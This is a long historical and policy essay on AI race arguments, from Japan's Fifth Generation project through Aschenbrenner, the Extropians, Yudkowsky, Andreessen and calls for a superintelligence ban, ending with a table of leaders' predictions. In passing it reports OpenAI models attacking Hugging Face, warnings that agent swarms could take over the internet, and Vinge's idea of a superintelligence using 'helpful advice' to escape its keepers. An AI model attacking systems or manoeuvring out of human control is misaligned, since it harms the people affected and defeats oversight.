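In 1989, ICOT showed its computer to American scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* reported that the machine was about the size of two refrigerators and could not talk. It had 16 processors, although the original plan had been for 1,000. The Japanese said a version with 64 was too heavy to ship. The Argonne scientists were still impressed, because ICOT had matched parallel hardware to logic programming better than American firms had. Fuchi now described this as the main goal and was satisfied with progress. McCarthy had predicted almost exactly this result, that the project would succeed as engineering but not produce intelligence.

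In June 1992 Fuchi admitted to the *New York Times* that the project had "failed to achieve such grand goals", according to the story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government had spent $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japanese computer companies did not want the software because the industry had moved in another direction since 1982. The project had at least trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

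The American programme, Strategic Computing, also missed its main goal. Roland concludes that it had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and that its managers dropped the weak parts and carried on under the name "high performance computing". One person at a Strategic Computing conference judged the programme by its funding, saying "We've got the money." Garvey complains that Americans called the Japanese project a failure without judging their own by the same standard.

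### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, revived the argument for a race in June 2024 in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. His case depended on an intelligence explosion, whereas Feigenbaum and McCorduck had mentioned a singularity but argued mostly about trade.

He extrapolated from OpenAI's models, which he wrote had gone from roughly the level of a preschool child in 2019 to that of a bright high-school student in 2023. The computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were worth about another threefold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring a second jump of about the same size. He therefore thought AGI, meaning a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Many copies of that model could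 then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and superintelligence would follow.

Aschenbrenner based his military conclusion on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He estimated that the coalition was 20 or 30 years ahead in technology. He argued that if superintelligence compressed many decades of research into a few years, a country that had it a year or two before its rivals might gain a similar advantage. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets from China much more closely, and he expected the government to take over the work in some form by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could slow down when the work became dangerous.

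That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. Under the plan, the government would sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies and give AI the highest priority in defence supply.

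President Trump's administration took up the race but changed its goal. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy was to combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data into one research system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order launching the mission compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up science with AI, and it could succeed without AGI.

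### Racing without believing in superintelligence

At a July 2025 event covered by CIO Dive, Trump said, "America is the country that started the AI race," and promised that America would win it. His adviser David Sacks described a global competition to lead the same day. A politician could say the same things about steel or shipbuilding. A June 2026 order combined the aim of winning the race with computer security, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect infrastructure and keep the United States the global leader.

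In September the heads of two leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a swarm of such agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports Trump's response on 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", but still appealed to rivalry with China, saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Vice President JD Vance also warned of an arms race with China.

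Two weeks later, Trump's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the definition that AI already had in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, including spam filters. Trump also asked for a new definition within 60 days. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion, at a time when 73% of people in one poll opposed a new data centre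 in their community.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of four senior officials to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He called the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The force's leading member, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, argued that risks of every kind grow when the United States is not ahead (InfoCom, *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης*, 2026).

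Politicians can argue for a national race without believing in superintelligence, as long as there is a rival and the technology matters, and Trump plainly thinks AI matters a great deal. In an ordinary technological race, the country in second place loses sales and some military strength but can try again with the next product. Belief in superintelligence adds the possibility that the first country to build it stays ahead for good, leaving the others no second chance. This could justify measures as extreme as a government takeover of the laboratories. It could also justify much more caution, because a machine powerful enough to settle the rivalry between two countries could do enormous damage if nobody controlled it. Aschenbrenner accepted both conclusions, whereas Trump agreed that the race was urgent but called the danger a hoax.

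### What China has said it wants

China's best-known statement of its aims in AI is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which its State Council issued in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, when it would be the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can be translated as either "the world's primary centre" or "a major world centre". Garvey renders the goal as "world domination in AI", which is much stronger than either, but he is right that the plan also called for civilian and military researchers to share their work.

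In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" policy, mostly for using AI. The council wanted AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from industry to public services. The Communist Party's Politburo had come closer to discussing AGI in April 2023, when it called for attention to *tongyong* artificial intelligence and its risks. That term can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI.

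These statements show that the government wants to be at or near the front in AI and to use it everywhere. None of them describes a project to build a superintelligence before the Americans do. A government might keep such a project secret, but then its published plans would not be evidence for it.

### The argument for racing

The case for a national race, against Japan or China, needs at least three premises:

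1. A country can gain a decisive lead, meaning one that its rivals cannot later close.
2. The rival is trying to gain it.
3. Delay is costly.

Nobody in the 1980s built the machines that were supposed to provide a decisive lead, so the decade can't show whether one is possible. It does show how easily rivals can get the research behind a lead. ICOT published its results in journals and then gave away its software. American companies today are far more secretive, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, only about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Aschenbrenner argues that four months will matter much more once AI does the research. He may be right, but the premise of a decisive lead then depends on an intelligence explosion, and a politician who doesn't expect one has no obvious reason to call a lead of a few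 months decisive.

Japan's aims were less clear than either side made out. Garvey describes the Fifth Generation in a later article as open, international and free of military influence, and the project had no plans for commercial products. But its Japanese planners, quoted by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, wrote that it would give the country "bargaining power". They wanted to lead in computing, which is a much smaller ambition than reducing America to farming. The claim that another country is trying to win is stronger for China, a military rival with some companies that openly aim at AGI. But the published evidence shows an ambition to lead, which falls short of the ambition to win permanently that the race argument requires.

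A rival's gains may be real even when a warning exaggerates them, as Japan's were in the 1980s. Its companies took most of the world market for memory chips during that decade, and Intel stopped making them in 1985. A warning in 1983 that Japan was overtaking parts of American electronics would have been right. That supports helping chip makers, but the book had called for a national project on machines that reason. Similarly, if China's advantage turns out to be that its factories and hospitals adopt AI faster, a secret American project to build AGI would do little about it.

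In hindsight, it seems the United States would have lost little by delaying in the 1980s, since the Japanese machine that Americans feared never arrived. But the people who had to decide in 1983 couldn't have known that, and the Western programmes may have helped American computing in ways that nobody can now separate out. What the country would lose by delaying AI today depends on the size of its lead and on whether its rival would slow down too. Trump has said both that the United States leads "by a lot" and that limits on AI would help China. Both may be true, but the larger the lead, the more safely the country could give up some of it to take precautions. Altman wanted the government's help with international coordination, which would make a slower pace safer still.

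Even if all three premises hold, a crash programme makes sense only if it would get results sooner. McCarthy doubted in 1983 that one would, because the missing discoveries could not be scheduled. His objection is weaker now, because for several years AI models have improved fairly predictably as companies trained them with more computing power, which a government can buy. But governments still do not know how to schedule the discovery of a method for keeping a superintelligence under control.

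A national programme can also intensify the race it was meant to win. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) dates the first such race from Japan's announcement in 1981. Japan spent about $400 million. The United States answered with Strategic Computing, budgeted at $1 billion over ten years, and by Garvey's account the size of that budget inspired the Europeans to spend $1.5 billion in five.

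## How did the idea of a singularity come to support both faster development and calls to stop?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race to superintelligence and build a large enough lead that it would be able to slow down. Most people who have taken the singularity seriously since the 1990s have favored one half of that plan. Some want governments to leave AI companies alone, and others want governments to stop them. Several people on both sides took the idea of a singularity from Vernor Vinge, and a few of them first argued about it on the same mailing list.

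### What Vinge predicted

Vinge's list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published attempt at the subject. His best-known essay on it was a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. In the main text, he gave a window of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

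Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer might achieve it, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might connect themselves to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Having four routes made the forecast more likely to come true but harder to evaluate. He did say there would be no singularity if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, because hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s. Single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip, and total computing power kept growing.

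Vinge thought human extinction was possible and doubted that people could control a superintelligent machine. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers (a year of thinking in about half a minute) could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competitors would favour more dangerous versions without them. He expected laws to fail for much the same reason. Still, he wrote that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that nobody may know which nudge is the right one.

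One reader could conclude from this that if nobody can stop the singularity, obstructing it is a waste of effort. Another could conclude that if it may kill everyone and the starting conditions matter, getting those conditions right is worth almost any amount of care. Vinge himself did not build a political programme on either conclusion.

### The Extropians and Kurzweil

The Extropians already wanted to use technology to live indefinitely, enhance their minds and settle space. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell had started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and an email list followed a few years later. One early Extropian principle was "spontaneous order", a phrase associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices coordinate an economy better than any planner can.

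In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's claims closely, and Vinge sent in replies. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves messages from two weeks of the exchange and shows how little the members agreed about what they were predicting.

Hanson thought the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer who had just turned 19. Yudkowsky imagined computers as able as human engineers taking two years to double the speed of computers. Running at the new speed, they would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so in theory computing power would become infinite by then.

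Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time for hardware had not shortened to match. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of positive feedback. He expected actual progress to be faster, because machines would improve the quality of thought as well as its speed. He thought that with a computer as powerful as a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

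Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software. Hanson gave up in some frustration, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about when or how fast those changes would come. Another member, Damien Sullivan, argued that the singularity had already happened. He reasoned that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but contracts, prices and companies allow thousands of people to build one, so a large firm is already a kind of superhuman intelligence.

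The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He based these predictions on what he called the law of accelerating returns, by which each technology helps people make the next one sooner. The accuracy of his earlier forecasts is disputed. Kurzweil's website republished Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?*, but Kurzweil is more optimistic than Vinge. He expects people to merge with their machines, which is close to Vinge's third route, and so become the superintelligence rather than be surpassed by it. In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

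### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky did more than anyone to turn the idea into a case for stopping, but he first supported faster development. On 1 January 2000 he sent the Extropians *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which had a target date of 2010. His email signature included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity". He and two backers founded the Singularity Institute that year. When another Extropian asked whether it was meant to do research or to exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

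Yudkowsky set out his reasons for building superintelligence quickly in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which traces the Singularitarian movement back to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" and, before that, to libertarian science fiction. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and anarcho-capitalists want markets to replace the state.) He argued that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. The superintelligence might at least have a conscience, so humanity's best chance was to build it as fast as possible. He added that delay would leave more people to die of old age, and that 150,000 people were already dying every day.

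He opposed banning even nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms, although he expected it to cause a short global war. He argued that a ban in democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a politician who learned to regulate it would soon want to regulate AI as well.

The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since traced this mistake to its founders' assumption that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, or how to make an AI's goals compatible with human ones. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the realisation to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that he was not ready to build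 anything of the sort.

He still thought a superintelligence could do at least as much as he had estimated before, and he still wanted people to live. But he had dropped the factual premise that a very intelligent machine would also be good. That premise implied that each day of delay would lead to 150,000 deaths a superintelligence could have prevented. Once he dropped it, he had reason to think that rushing to build one could kill everyone.

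Dropping the premise left open what to do next. In the comments on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued that making a machine safe would take longer than making it powerful, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would finish second and have no influence on the result. He wanted to make the first powerful machine as safe as possible, because he thought it was probably the one that mattered. One reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg's reasoning has since become a common justification for AI companies that describe themselves as careful.

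Yudkowsky still doubted that legislation could work after he had lost his early hopes for superintelligence. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview with Horgan, he could think of no law that would delay AI for very long in a world full of computers. By March 2023 he was calling in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. The largest models then needed thousands of specialised chips in one place, which governments could find much more easily than every computer on earth. He has never explained away the risk he saw in 2000, that a ban might favour whoever ignores it, but air strikes would partly address it.

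### From abundance to "do not regulate"

Others kept the libertarian half. Richard Barbrook, the critic of IBM's pavilion, and his colleague Andy Cameron had described their way of thinking in *The Californian Ideology* (1995) as a mixture of free-market economics, cybernetics and hippie individualism, spread by magazines such as *Wired*. Barbrook and Cameron mention the "Extropian cult" only in passing. Most of their examples concern the internet, which *Wired* and its favourite writers expected to dissolve big government and turn everyone into a trader.

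Barbrook and Cameron objected that this gave "a technological proof to a libertarian political philosophy". People who want lower taxes and fewer rules normally have to persuade voters, but if they believe that technology will bring these about anyway, they can skip the persuasion and treat disagreement as ignorance of the future.

"The Californian Ideology" responded with historical examples of the computer industry's reliance on government support and unpaid work. The British government had paid £17,470 towards Charles Babbage's calculating engine by 1834, and IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one. The longer version of the essay adds that the internet depended almost completely on federal money for its first twenty years, and that hobbyists wrote much of its software for free. When Japanese companies threatened the American chip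 industry, California's libertarian executives willingly joined a state-organised cartel.

This refutes the story that private enterprise built computing alone. It does not show that governments should regulate the resulting technology, because paying for research and restricting its use are different policies. Barbrook and Cameron's own model has also aged badly. They recommended learning from Minitel, a French network that grew because the state telephone company gave away terminals. The internet made Minitel obsolete, and France closed it in 2012. According to the publisher of a later edition, *The Internet Revolution*, Silicon Valley's enthusiasts denounced Barbrook and Cameron as "looney lefties".

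The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, gave the free-market argument its best-known modern form in October 2023. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reaches his conclusion in roughly these steps:

1. Everything good depends on growth, and technology is "the only perpetual source of growth".
2. Free markets organise technology best, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and no planner can collect it.
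3. Markets and technology together form a "techno-capital machine". Invention lowers prices, people spend what they save on new things, and the new demand pays for more invention.
4. Intelligence drives the whole process, AI multiplies intelligence, and we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff".
5. Therefore "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and the deaths that a missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

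The last step repeats Yudkowsky's argument of 2000 with a harsher name for delay. The argument includes the people AI would save but leaves out those it might kill. A regulator who holds back a good drug for a year lets some patients die who would have recovered, but one who approves a poisonous drug kills others, so judging the delay requires estimating both numbers. Andreessen does not estimate the deaths AI might cause. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", and he asserts that "all the machines work for us". Vinge had denied this, writing that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

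Andreessen's argument is better on who gains. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, and the rest goes to everyone else. If AI follows that pattern, the public would lose most from delay, but an average over past inventions is weak evidence about one that might differ from all of them. Andreessen also rejects a basic income, the usual remedy for lost jobs. He writes that it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and he considers it unnecessary because comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Herbert Simon made the same argument about employment in 1960, and Andreessen's version has the same weakness about pay.

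The manifesto gives no date for the takeoff, so nobody can ever judge the prediction's accuracy. Andreessen calls his outlook "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's denial that it is political is hard to accept because the manifesto names "statism" and "central planning" as enemies.

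Andreessen had by then adopted the label of an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose members call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that he used "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. One of them, who posted as Beff Jezos, turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

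In their founding notes of 2022, the movement's leaders wrote that it aims to follow the "will of the universe". They meant that physics favours civilisations which capture and use more and more energy, and that people should go along with this. They also professed no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", so he disagrees with the movement he joined on a fairly important point. Even if the physics were right, it would not settle the politics, because people can choose to work against physical tendencies.

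### From danger to a halt

Many of the people who first worked on the risks of AI were longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. They reason that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that some present choices affect whether and how they live. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also took part in the Extropian debates, argued that if civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of that future. By this reasoning, even someone who longs for the abundance Andreessen describes should accept a very long delay in exchange for a little more safety.

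Critics of longtermism object that nobody can foresee an action's effects so far into the future, and that a large enough imaginary population can justify almost any sacrifice by people living today. These are serious objections to the stronger forms of longtermism, but they matter less to the case for a halt, because the people making that case expect the danger soon. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of more than 800 million lives, without counting future generations. His estimate is open to doubt, but the case for a halt does not depend on longtermism.

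The early open letters were cautious compared with what followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading laboratory announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which did not commit them to any specific action.

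In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Probably few of them got the idea from the Extropians. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and governments could interpret that condition very differently depending on how eager they were to develop superintelligence.

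Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put the demand on the front pages in September 2026. The 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Prospect found it odd that a junior employee had started such a panic by repeating warnings that were at least twelve years old. Hubinger supported him with the 10% estimate, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Coxon added that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in effect rejecting Legg's 2008 argument that careful people should reach superintelligence first.

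That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules existed, and create a new cabinet-level agency. In November, after Meta's AI chief wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress could not wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted both measures and a national moratorium on data centres, and he asked the new Democratic majority to stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs". He had proposed a robot tax and a shorter working week a year earlier, and for him the ban is part of an older campaign against concentrated wealth.

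Such a ban requires a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built the machine, so the bill pairs the ban with a pause on advanced AI generally. It also requires other countries to agree. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, proposed that the United States stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China. Vinge would have expected this plan to fail. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a partial counterexample. After the First World War, nearly every Western commentator feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation, and this fear helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building by the major powers. The treaty held for over a decade but lapsed in 1936 after Japan renounced it. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships, but a finished model is easier to hide because it fits on a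 few disks.

### Programmes for people who do not expect superintelligence

When Andreessen published his manifesto, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that he and the people who wanted a pause agreed that AI would determine the fate of civilisation. A third group, many of them academics, dismissed both views as "AI hype". This group's forecast that nothing extraordinary will happen soon also favours some policies over others, even if it looks like only a low estimate of what the machines can do.

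The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades. They separate four stages that people often confuse: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The first stage can be very fast even when the last is slow. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

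They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without approval, and they think this oversight will make up a growing share of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if change takes decades, governments have time to adapt and should concentrate on resilience, for instance by hardening computer networks against attacks from any source. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved developers, because such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate power in the companies that won approval. On their view, a ban on superintelligence seems to sacrifice a lot to prevent something unlikely. But unlike Andreessen, they want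 regulators to do a good deal of work.

All this depends on a forecast as much as Sanders's bill does. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, institutions planning to adapt over thirty years would be badly unprepared, and nobody could recall freely available models. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the problem and recommend measures that would help under several different futures, such as stronger network security. But a government deciding whether to require licences or impose a pause has to rely on one forecast or the other, even if it decides to do neither.

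Other sceptics draw different conclusions. Disbelief in superintelligence can support breaking the power of AI companies, regulating their present products, or leaving them alone. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and said the danger lay in "technofascists" who control the software. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from governing existing technology. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax and used that to argue for fewer restrictions.

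Flat denial has become harder to defend since OpenAI's models settled several long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept those results and keep their main point, because proofs are progress at the first of their four stages. Evidence against their argument would have to show hospitals, courts and factories reorganising within a few years.

### Is it all one ideology?

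Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped most of these movements together in a 2024 paper, coining the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. Rationalists here are the community that grew around Yudkowsky's writings, and effective altruists try to calculate where money and effort do the most good. Gebru and Torres claim that the seven movements overlap in membership, descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the attempt to build AGI by promising utopia. They would prefer systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

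Much of the history supports them. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky took part in the same discussions in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky himself described how the movements are related. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Andreessen and the longtermists also picture a similar future. He wants at least 50 billion people on earth and then many more on other planets, and they care so much about extinction partly because they hope for a future of that size. In 2000 Yudkowsky could even imagine humanity sharing the goal of a superintelligence that exterminated it, since dying "in the creation of something better" seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. The founders of e/acc have expressed rather similar views.

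One objection is that Andreessen wants no slowdown, while Yudkowsky would bomb data centres to enforce a halt. Torres replies that the two camps share a goal but disagree about the dangers of pursuing it. That is true of some of the leading figures, and the 2025 statement supports this reading because it allows for its ban to be lifted one day.

But a legislature has to vote on what happens next year, and on that question the two programmes are opposites, so a theory that puts them in one category cannot help legislators choose. The thesis also covers only part of the present coalition. Sanders wants to break the power of technology companies, Bannon is a nationalist, and Hinton spent his career on neural networks rather than on plans for settling the galaxy. A forecast with disreputable origins can still be true. Palladium's essay is sceptical of technological doom in general, but it accepts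 that each such prediction has its own reasoning and that people should evaluate it separately. Gebru and Torres have explained quite well where many of the founders got their hopes. Their explanation is a reason to examine those hopes closely, but it doesn't settle whether the machines are dangerous.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Prospect likewise accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are so clever. It notes that enthusiasts and prophets of doom "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". On this view, warning that a product might end the world is also a way of boasting about it. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists naively believe both groups while putting critics in a "sceptics box".

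This may fit some executives who warn about AI and go on building it. Fithian noticed that Meta's AI chief asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" but never offered to slow his own laboratory or asked the government to make him. It fits other people much less well. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, Coxon gave up his job, and Yudkowsky has no model to sell. They ask the government to forbid the product, which would be an unusual way to promote it. A halt to all training would stop the leading firms first rather than protect them from competitors, though it is fair to suspect some licensing schemes of protecting them.

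Bender also has an objection about expertise, which applies whatever people's motives are. People who build a system know how it works, but they have no special knowledge of how governments, labour markets or armies will respond to it. Coxon's sincerity strongly suggests that he is frightened, but it is only modest evidence that he is right.

A sincere warning about a technology can still promote it. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about twenty years when Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

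## What have today's technology leaders predicted, and how have those predictions fared?

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". A year and a half earlier, he had credited Yudkowsky with speeding up the work on AGI.

Two thousand days from the essay's date of 23 September is March 2030, 3,000 is December 2032 and 4,000 is September 2035. The forecast covers five and a half years even if "a few" means no more than four. Altman did not define superintelligence in the essay. He said only that it was possible in that time and that it might take longer, so the forecast would not be proved false if nobody had built one by the end of 2035.

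### Fourteen predictions

Other technology leaders have made predictions that are easier to check, and a few that are harder. In the table, "late" means the prediction came true after its deadline, and "untestable" means the speaker gave no firm deadline or no way to measure success.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Definition used | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg (DeepMind), December 2011 | Human-level AGI, with 2025 the likeliest single year and 2028 the average | "Human level", with no test | 2025 to 2028 | Not yet due |
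| Mark Zuckerberg (Facebook), April 2016 | "better than human level at all of the primary human senses" in five to ten years | Vision, hearing, language and general cognition | April 2026 | Missed |
| Yann LeCun (Meta), January 2022 | No language model will ever learn from text that pushing a table moves the object on it | Learning this from text alone, however powerful the model | None ("never") | Missed: models could do it by 2023 |
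| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), March 2024 | AI will do well on every test people can list, within five years | AGI as success in human tests | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk (Tesla, xAI), April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | None | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Masayoshi Son (SoftBank), June 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people in about ten years | Superintelligence as a multiple of human intelligence | About 2035 | Untestable |
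| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2024 | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" | None | March 2030 to September 2035 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | None, only an earliest date | Untestable |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Share of code written | September 2025 and March 2026 | Late, and only at some companies |
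| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | All the cognitive abilities that people have | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | None | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction | September 2026 | Met |
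| Elon Musk, 31 August 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | Any task on a computer | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
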